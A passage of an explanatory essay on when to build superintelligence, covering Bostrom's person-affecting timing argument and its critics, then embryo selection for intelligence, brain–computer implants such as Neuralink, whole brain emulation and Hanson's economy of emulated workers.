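An average of 40 years left to live hides a conflict of interest. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately, because their break-even risk is 54 per cent. A child with 70 years left has a break-even risk of 11 per cent and should want to wait 14 years. The sick and the poor also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

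Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. The view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years would favour the young and a later date, but Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He expects people's concern for their families to make little difference overall, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'.

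### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that there would be much less reason to hurry if medicine could cure ageing without superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, and the longer wait might be worthwhile.

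DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to greatly extend the lives of people now alive. The omission matters because this likelihood affects the threshold in the now-or-never choice. If there is a one-in-four chance that ordinary medicine will give them 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1400, or 380 years, and the threshold falls from 97 to 73 per cent. At even odds, it falls to 49 per cent.

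Bostrom answered that research on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to see what such AI can do for medicine before building anything more dangerous.

### Preferences and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the harshest reply, *Full speed ahead!*. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and was shocked that a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk had mostly come out in favour of rushing. He calls the paper's statement that it adopts only a person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects, even though readers remember the conclusion and forget that it depends on that view.

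There is some evidence for this worry. In *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, Clark (2026) summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. Bostrom had written that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He went further in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks the stance is worth studying separately because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

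Häggström's second complaint is that the model measures how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. But many people do want humanity to continue after their deaths. Bostrom's calculation doesn't count that wish as one of their interests, although a person-affecting view could.

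Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy is weak here because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only his own life, while building superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including those who had refused. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient still needs to know the odds, and that anyone can study them without deciding who should make the choice.

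### If future generations count

One critic in the same discussion applied the argument to the past. Any earlier generation offered a slim chance of immortality would have had the same reason to risk everything for it, and if the gamble had failed, nobody alive today would have been born. Someone who thinks that would have been a terrible loss is not relying on the person-affecting view alone.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view. It argues that slow technological development loses an enormous amount of value, because people could use the resources of space to support vast numbers of good lives. But losing that whole future would be far worse than reaching it late. As Bostrom now summarises the result, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve.

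Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds ten million years of flourishing on average, while a delay of a thousand years takes away only a ten-thousandth as much. But everyone now alive would die before the delay ended, which is why the two views disagree so sharply about timing.

Waiting is still risky on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. In a model of this kind, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, *h*, replaces the yearly chance that a person dies. The best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If *h* is 0.1 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the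 AI risk each year, humanity should launch when the risk is just under 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that means waiting 29 years, compared with 8 months when only people now alive count. If *h* is 0.5 per cent, humanity should launch after 14 years, at a risk of about 4.5 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

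Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal view in the 2026 paper but left it for future work, which he says may never get done. A reader considered a compromise in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

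## Raising human intelligence by embryo selection

A long wait before superintelligence would give people time to become more intelligent. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) examined how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. They expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, but thought the changes could be very large if researchers also learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. American companies now sell embryo selection. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that much more powerful genetic methods will produce the people who make superintelligence safe.

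### How parents choose among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic collects several eggs, fertilises them in a laboratory and grows the embryos for a few days before transferring one to the womb. Before the transfer, technicians can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. Clinics have long used such tests to find diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Sickle cell disease, for example, comes from a particular mutation in one gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

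Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and on upbringing, health and luck. To predict it, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much each variant tends to go with a higher or lower result. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person or embryo:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

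Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and *b* is the estimated effect of each copy. If *b* is 0.1 IQ points, an embryo with two copies gets 0.2 points for that variant.

A score can predict well across a population for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. If a variant is more common in rich families, whose children also go to better schools, the variant's weight in the score will include the effect of the schools. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains that genetic differences between siblings arise almost at random when parents pass on their genes, while differences between families include lasting advantages that all the siblings share. A score's usefulness for embryo selection therefore depends on how well it predicts differences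 between siblings.

### How much parents can expect to gain

Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is

gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × spread among siblings × accuracy within families.

The expected maximum is how far above average the best of *n* embryos is expected to be, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread is the standard deviation of the siblings' genetic potential, which Shulman and Bostrom put at 7.5 IQ points. This figure can be derived by assuming that the variants a score could capture account for half of the variance in IQ, and that siblings have half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. Since IQ has a standard deviation of 15, the spread is then 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and this genetic potential, and ranges from 0 for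 a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

Selecting the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic predictor would give a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's work, compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

Real scores are much less accurate. Researchers usually report the share of the variance in IQ that a score explains, and on the assumptions above the accuracy is the square root of that share divided by 0.5. The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a 2022 sibling study by Howe and colleagues, which implies that no score of the usual kind could explain more than 14 per cent within families. The essay puts the figure for a current published score at 4.9 per cent. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics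 offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo tests, reported in September 2026 that its model explained about 19 per cent.

| Score | Variance explained | Accuracy | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 50% | 1.00 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 0.62 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Ceiling from the sibling study | 14% | 0.53 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
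| Published score | 4.9% | 0.31 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |

Nucleus estimates a gain of 7.2 points from ten embryos, which is almost exactly what the formula gives. It also reports a figure of 14.3 points, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten. The gain from selection should be measured from the average embryo, because that is what parents could expect if they chose at random.

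Unreliable tests may explain how a company's score could exceed the ceiling. Many of these studies rely on UK Biobank, a large health database whose main reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Luck causes some of the differences in people's results, and genes can't predict luck, so a genetic score predicts underlying ability better than it predicts test results. The developers of another commercial score found a correlation of 0.36 with siblings' results on this test, and 0.46 after correcting for its unreliability. With ten embryos, the correction raises the gain from 5.8 to 7.4 points. It would also raise the ceiling from 14 to about 23 per cent if the tests used to estimate it were equally unreliable. The correction is standard, but outsiders can't verify the score because its developers keep the details secret.

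In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a smaller gain of about 2.5 IQ points, using the genetic scores available at the time. They derived the estimate from the theory that animal breeders use, then checked it against data from large families. It is largely compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, which assumed a perfect score. Karavani and colleagues also found that each extra embryo adds less than the one before. In one example, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about ten months of schooling, but adding another ten months would take a thousand embryos.

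Most couples would gain less than the table suggests. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and many transfers don't lead to a birth. If each embryo has an even chance of becoming a baby, parents will often end up with their second or third choice, and the gain from Nucleus's score falls from 7.1 to 5.2 points. The gain is also only an average. If siblings' actual IQs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, the child with the best of ten scores has roughly a one-in-three chance of being less intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling would have been.

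Small gains could still matter if enough people had them. If every child gained 7 IQ points, the share with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. But if only one couple in a hundred used embryo selection, the number of children above that level would rise by about 3 per cent.

### What companies sell and what the law allows

The start-up Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). When the service launched in 2025, it cost $5,999 for up to 20 embryos (Particle.news, *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits*). A second company, Herasight, also tests embryos for intelligence. A cycle of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars, not including any such test (Live Science, 2026).

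All the estimated gains are calculations, because nobody has followed a group of children chosen for intelligence to see how clever they became. The first baby publicly known to have come from any kind of polygenic selection was announced only in 2021. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims in its embryo screening ads. It found that the company's evidence didn't show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). This finding is compatible with an average gain of several points, because selecting embryos by a genetic score can raise IQ on average without reliably identifying the embryo that would have the highest.

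The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) opposes the practice. A report announced by ASRM (2025) concluded that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use, even to screen for disease. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), by ASRM's ethics committee, added that choosing traits is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. These opinions don't bind companies, and Nucleus Genomics's predictions have no federal oversight, according to Particle.news. Selecting embryos for certain characteristics is illegal in Britain and India, and the company has had to limit its services there, according to the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics*.

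### Iterated selection and gene editing

Choosing once among a few embryos can't take a child far beyond what the parents might have had by luck. Iterated embryo selection could. Carl Shulman first described its current form in 2009, and it has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
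3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Five rounds of selection would take two and a half years, whereas five human generations take more than a century. If each round added 11.5 points, five would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to about 158. On a normal curve, about one person in 18,000 scores that high.

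This is an upper estimate, because no existing score predicts intelligence perfectly and each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available to the next. Scores may also be less reliable far outside the range of the people used to develop them. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that prediction stayed linear across the range of scores, and that people three standard deviations above the average score were one to two standard deviations ahead in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. But several rounds of selection would produce embryos with scores that no living person has.

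The main technical obstacle, according to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but doing this safely in humans is much harder, and errors could accumulate over several rounds of selection. To avoid inbreeding, a programme would need many donors or have to use much of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which parents may dislike.

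The same technology would make ordinary selection more powerful, because a couple could have hundreds of eggs. Selecting from a hundred embryos, using a score as accurate as Nucleus claims its own to be, would add nearly 12 IQ points.

Gene editing avoids the need for many embryos, since it changes the DNA of one. But intelligence depends on many variants, so a large gain would take many edits. If a typical useful edit added 0.1 points, a gain of 10 points would take a hundred edits. Researchers would have to know which variants actually cause the differences, because many in a polygenic score only sit near the ones that do. They would also have to make every edit without damaging the rest of the genome. When He Jiankui edited human embryos, he tried to alter only one gene. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks editing many genes at once may be quite a few years away, according to SynBioBeta's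 *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. The technical difficulties support his view, though his company sells embryo selection and so has an interest in saying this.

### Objections to choosing children for intelligence

The most common objection is inequality. Live Science warns that if the tests improve while only the wealthy can afford them, social inequalities between Americans could become biological ones. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes some families as already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't. Defenders reply that rich parents already buy private schools and tutors, and that the remedy is public funding, not a ban. This reply is reasonable for a gain of 4 points but much weaker for iterated selection, because a few years of unequal access could produce a 50-point gap that no school could close.

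No child consents to its genes, whether or not its parents selected it as an embryo. Selection doesn't make the chosen child worse off, because otherwise a different child would have been born. It is therefore hard to say whom selection harms on the person-affecting view, which holds that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Editing is different because it alters an embryo that might have been born anyway, so a mistake could leave that particular person worse off. Apart from consent, a child whose parents paid for a high score may grow up under expectations that the score never justified.

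Some critics think embryo selection insults people with disabilities by treating their lives as less worth living. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* describes related criticisms of older tests: that screening for single-gene diseases reduces people to their genes, and that choosing a child's sex reinforces discrimination against women. The usual reply is that wanting a trait for one's child implies nothing about the worth of people without it. Women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida without showing contempt for anyone who has it. It is harder to answer the practical objection that public support for people with a disability may shrink if fewer people have it and others see it as something parents could have avoided.

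Selection might also have side effects, because most variants affect several traits. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *Charting the cognitive development of children* found almost no meaningful difference in behaviour problems between people with very high and very low scores. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* cites a strange result from UK Biobank, where the genetic effects on people's own test results were negatively correlated, at −0.59, with the effects associated with their parents' genes. The essay's suggested explanation is an unknown source of error, which would mean that researchers don't fully understand what the scores measure.

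Choosing for intelligence also limits parents' ability to select for other traits, even if it has no side effects. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, another company, Genomic Prediction, has claimed that picking the best of five embryos can cut the risk of type 2 diabetes from 30 to 20 per cent. Parents who pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ give up most of that benefit, unless it also scores well on diabetes risk.

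### Enhanced people as the builders of superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence, but they don't seem to want the ban to be permanent. Bostrom notes their suggestion that a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses should help humanity through the transition. The idea is that making a superintelligence safe may be too hard for the people now working on it, and that more intelligent people might succeed or at least recognise that they were failing.

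Ordinary embryo selection can't produce such a team. If IQ followed the same normal curve everywhere, about 440,000 people would already score 158 or more, so even five perfect rounds of iterated selection would only produce children as intelligent as some people already alive. The plan requires people well beyond the present human range, which would take many rounds of selection or a great deal of editing. Persuading more of the existing 440,000 to work on the problem would be a quicker and cheaper way to begin.

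The plan is also slow. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and even Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, when the child would be twelve. Iterated selection would take longer. If researchers needed ten years to make usable human eggs and sperm, and another two and a half for five rounds of selection, the first children would reach 25 in about 2065.

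The treaty would therefore have to last almost forty years. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a two-thirds chance of lasting that long. If people have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumes, more than 60 per cent of those now alive would die in the meantime. Whether any long delay is worthwhile depends largely on whether future generations count.

Bostrom made a more moderate case for enhancement in an article for The Conversation. He expected enhancement to bring superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, and he didn't think it would let humans keep up with machines. He still thought it would be better on balance if "a more competent breed of human" oversaw the arrival of superintelligence.

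Whether he is right depends on what the extra intelligence speeds up, because enhancement helps only if AI safety gains more from it than AI development does. If enhanced researchers made both advance twice as fast, superintelligence would arrive in half the time with the same amount of safety work behind it, and governments would have less time to prepare. Safety could plausibly gain more if its hardest part is foreseeing mistakes that nobody can correct afterwards, since trial and error can't replace insight there. A treaty would help by forbidding the enhanced researchers to work on more powerful AI. But a more intelligent population would make it easier for a secret project to succeed, which would raise the yearly chance that the treaty fails.

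The members of such a team would also need to be trustworthy, because their decision would affect everyone, and a brilliant person can be reckless or dishonest. Selection can do little about this, because polygenic scores predict behaviour even less well than they predict intelligence. The members might also refuse the job. They would have had no say in being created for it, and raising them to feel that they owed it to humanity would be a questionable way to treat a child.

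If superintelligence could arrive within fifteen years, enhancement would have to work on people who are already adults, which is one attraction of connecting brains to computers.

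## Joining brains to machines and copying brains into software

Sam Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that humanity could either join with machines or be surpassed by them. People could serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system) and then fade away, or they could work out what a successful merge looks like. Altman thought a merge was probably the best available outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. By "merge" he could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already started the process.

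He hardly considered not building the machines, since he believed that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. Bostrom's completion conjecture makes the same claim but allows an exception for a lasting ban. The argument about conflict also has a gap, because connecting a person to a machine doesn't give the two the same goals, and someone who distrusts a computer can stop using it more easily than an implant.

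Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, has similarly argued that people must merge with AI or become obsolete. *AI as IA* says that how this would happen is much less clear. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also backs the merge, partly because its author thinks holding AI back would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion.

### What implants could do by late 2026

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain–computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a computer by recording from the brain or stimulating it. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes its N1 implant, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair. A surgeon removes a piece of skull and a robot inserts the threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move a hand, software turns the activity of neurons near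 the threads into commands for a cursor.

The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Before his operation in January 2024, he tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth, according to Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay. By January 2026 the company had 21 participants. Seven of them had surgery in London in the last three months of 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 there were more than 30, and American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

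Researchers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits pick one option out of 1,024. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 2017 results for three patients with earlier implants. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an account of a company update on the fan site Tesla North, gives Neuralink's more recent figures. For an independent comparison, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who used another team's implant at home.

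| Who controlled the cursor | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Three patients in 2017 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 |
| The man with ALS | 2.9 |
| Neuralink's fastest participants | over 10 |
| Able-bodied people with a mouse, by Neuralink's account | 8 to 10 |

The man with ALS had electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and he gained more from talking than from using the cursor. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that over two years of daily use the device turned his attempts to speak into words with 99 per cent accuracy, and that he works full time. These are wonderful results for people who have lost their speech or the use of their hands. But they restore abilities that most people already have, and nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

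Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which came out of secrecy in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. Bowden's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (2026) says the company aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and without surgery. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) calls it a research lab and promises "much higher bandwidth", but gives no measurements. Electrodes do leave room for more bandwidth. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 of them capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, though Aleph is developing an alternative and so has a reason to stress their limits.

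### Whether a faster connection would let people keep up

Musk has predicted that implants will beat the old speed records by orders of magnitude. That would help people keep up with machines only if their brains had much more to send, which the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that almost all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second.

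Typing shows how they reached the figure. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They got similar results for speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in vastly more, nearly all of which the brain discards. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* goes through their calculation for one eye, in which 6 million light-sensitive cells, each producing 270 bits a second, give a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second.

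Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute, which by the same arithmetic is a little over 3 bits a second. The company's target of 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation, is just under 12 bits a second. An implant that hit the target would be about as fast as a phone call, and Zheng and Meister have joked that such devices may end up at that speed.

The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone turning a Rubik's cube also coordinates muscles, grip and balance, none of which adds to the total. The measurements all come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans in the head that an implant might tap. Jiang considers this an open empirical question but expects strongly diminishing returns. A brain contains many half-formed words and impulses that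 its owner would never express. The more of them a device can read, the more the person has to confirm or reject, which takes time. Judging a merge by how much data the hardware can carry is therefore a mistake. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant, but that figure comes from a benchmark of the device and doesn't mean a person could make choices twenty times as fast.

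Sending information into the brain has limits too. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload the ability to play the piano, because a pianist's brain activity is shaped by that pianist's own hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might still speed up practice.

Even a perfect brain-machine connection would do little to help a person compete with a fast machine. Suppose a problem takes a person ten hours, nine of thinking and one of typing and reading. Eliminating the typing and reading would make the person only 1.1 times as fast. If a machine then did nine tenths of the thinking at a thousand times human speed, its share would take about 30 seconds and the person's would take 54 minutes, or 99 per cent of the total. Giving the machine the person's share too would save far more time than improving the implant.

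It is also doubtful that the human in such a pair is more intelligent. *AI as IA* distinguishes an enhancement, which improves how a person functions, from a tool such as a calculator, which does the sum for the person. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark have questioned that boundary. They imagined a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, an implanted AI could be part of someone's mind too. But a mind in which the AI does almost all the thinking would be mostly AI.

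If people need only steer, as a defender of merging could answer, a keyboard is fast enough. It already carries ten bits a second, which is plenty for steering, since a president can change a country with one signature a day. People who direct a much cleverer system struggle mainly because they can't tell which of its proposals are good, and a faster connection doesn't fix that. An implant that improved their understanding might, but if it worked by changing what they found convincing, they would need to trust it before they switched it on.

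### How to copy a brain

Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that in "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge, people upload their brains into the cloud, and that he would love it (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). An uploaded person would think entirely on computer hardware, so no slow biological part would hold the rest back.

Researchers call the technical goal of copying a brain into software whole brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If it were asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation of the diarist would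 remember the event or say it had forgotten.

With current methods, copying a brain would take five steps.

1. *Preserve.* Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that its structure stops changing. Nobody survives this, so the person must already be dead or agree to die.
2. *Scan.* They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope that can show individual synapses, the connections between neurons.
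3. *Reconstruct.* Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome.
4. *Model.* Researchers give each neuron and synapse equations that describe how it responds to signals. The wiring doesn't settle the numbers in those equations, so they also need recordings from living brains.
5. *Run.* A computer works out the activity moment by moment. It also needs a real or simulated body to supply sights, sounds and hormones and to carry out movements.

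How hard it is to copy a brain into software depends on how much detail the copy needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that listed possible levels of detail, from crude models of whole brain regions down to individual molecules. They estimated, for each level, the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed and the year when a million dollars would buy it.

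| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Expected for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' firing and the strength of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

The figure of 10¹⁸ comes from multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and a thousand updates a second. The forecast for it was too optimistic, since the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips now limit large simulations more than raw speed does, and that the lack of data about real brains is a more basic problem still.

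### How far emulation has got

Mapping has improved the most. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first complete connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers have mapped several adult fruit flies, and in October 2025 a team released the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Tracing them at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

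The largest detailed map from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. The researchers had also recorded activity in that piece of brain while the mouse was alive, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such matched data as exceptionally rare. No method has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once, and the size of brain that people can map is growing much faster than the size they can record. To copy a human brain, someone would have to work out what its neurons do from their structure, which nobody knows how to do.

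Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. Models now reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but forty years later a validated emulation is still a goal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so neglect may explain some of the delay. Researchers also don't know which details a faithful copy needs. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust how whole networks behave could all matter.

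Emulation is therefore unlikely to arrive in time to prepare people for superintelligence unless AI development stops for decades or AI does most of the neuroscience. But if AI can do that, it will already be ahead of the people who hope to catch up by uploading.

### Whether the copy would be you

Even if the emulation is conscious and remembers your life, you might still have died in the scanner. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gives one argument that people would survive uploading and another that they wouldn't.

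In the hopeful argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job, and he goes on working, joking and remembering throughout. After a hundred months none of his biological brain is left. So little changes each month that it is hard to believe he dies in any particular one. But if he is the same person after each operation as before it, he is the same person at the end. The surgeons could also replace everything in an hour or a second, so a quick upload looks like the gradual one speeded up.

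The pessimistic argument starts with a scanner that does no harm. Dave walks out of the clinic while a digital copy of him wakes up on a computer. They can't both be Dave, because they are two people who will lead different lives, and the man who walked out has the better claim to be him. If somebody then shot him, the copy's existence would be little comfort. A destructive scan makes the same copy and kills the original slightly earlier, so it is hard to see how Dave could survive that either.

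Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading and much less sure about the destructive kind. But the argument for gradual uploading has a familiar weakness. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Dave might fade out in the same way, without dying in any particular month. And if the surgeons kept every neuron they removed and later reassembled the old brain, two people would claim to be Dave, one with his continuous history and the other with his original brain.

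The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it matters that someone in the future has memories, character and plans connected to yours in the right way, but not whether that person is strictly you. Someone who can believe this has much less to fear from copying. Many people can't, and no experiment could settle whether the original had survived, because the copy would sincerely report having survived either way.

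A dying patient has little to lose by trying uploading. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies. A healthy thirty-year-old would risk losing about fifty years of life, because philosophers dispute whether the copy would be the same person. Researchers' current scanning methods also all destroy the brain, and Chalmers trusts this version of uploading less. If copies aren't the originals, uploading all of humanity would kill everyone. That would be a catastrophe on the person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view the value of billions of copies could outweigh the deaths.

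### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson set most of these puzzles aside in *The Age of Em* (2016) and asked how brain emulations, or "ems", would change the economy. He assumed that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, that nobody understands them well enough to redesign them much, and that anyone with the hardware can copy them cheaply.

He concluded that their wages would fall almost to the cost of running them. Suppose a good accountant earns $50,000 a year, and a computer that runs an emulated accountant costs $2,000 a year, including electricity and cooling. Whoever makes another copy earns $48,000 a year from it, so people keep making copies, and each one pushes wages down a little. Copying remains profitable until the wage is close to $2,000. If every doubling of the workforce cut wages by 20 per cent, reaching that point would take between 14 and 15 doublings.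 A human population would need many centuries to double that many times, but emulated accountants can be copied as trained adults, ready to work immediately. The wage would fall further as hardware became cheaper.

Even if most emulated people refused to be copied for such low pay, employers would copy the few who accepted. Hanson expected most ems to descend from at most a few hundred people, chosen for being extremely productive and willing to work hard. Many copies would exist only to do one task, then end or retire. He didn't think their lives would be miserable, since software never needs to go hungry and a pleasant virtual office costs very little. Ordinary humans couldn't live on an em's wage. Those who owned shares or land could become rich as the economy grew, and the others would depend on charity or the state.

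Torres expects the opposite problem, that billionaires would keep uploading for themselves and shut everyone else out. That may be true of uploading as a comfortable afterlife, because somebody has to pay for the computers, but it is less convincing for workers. In Hanson's economy, an employer would pay to scan a poor person of exceptional talent, then own a large part of what the copies earned. This is hardly more reassuring, because most people wouldn't be productive enough to be copied.

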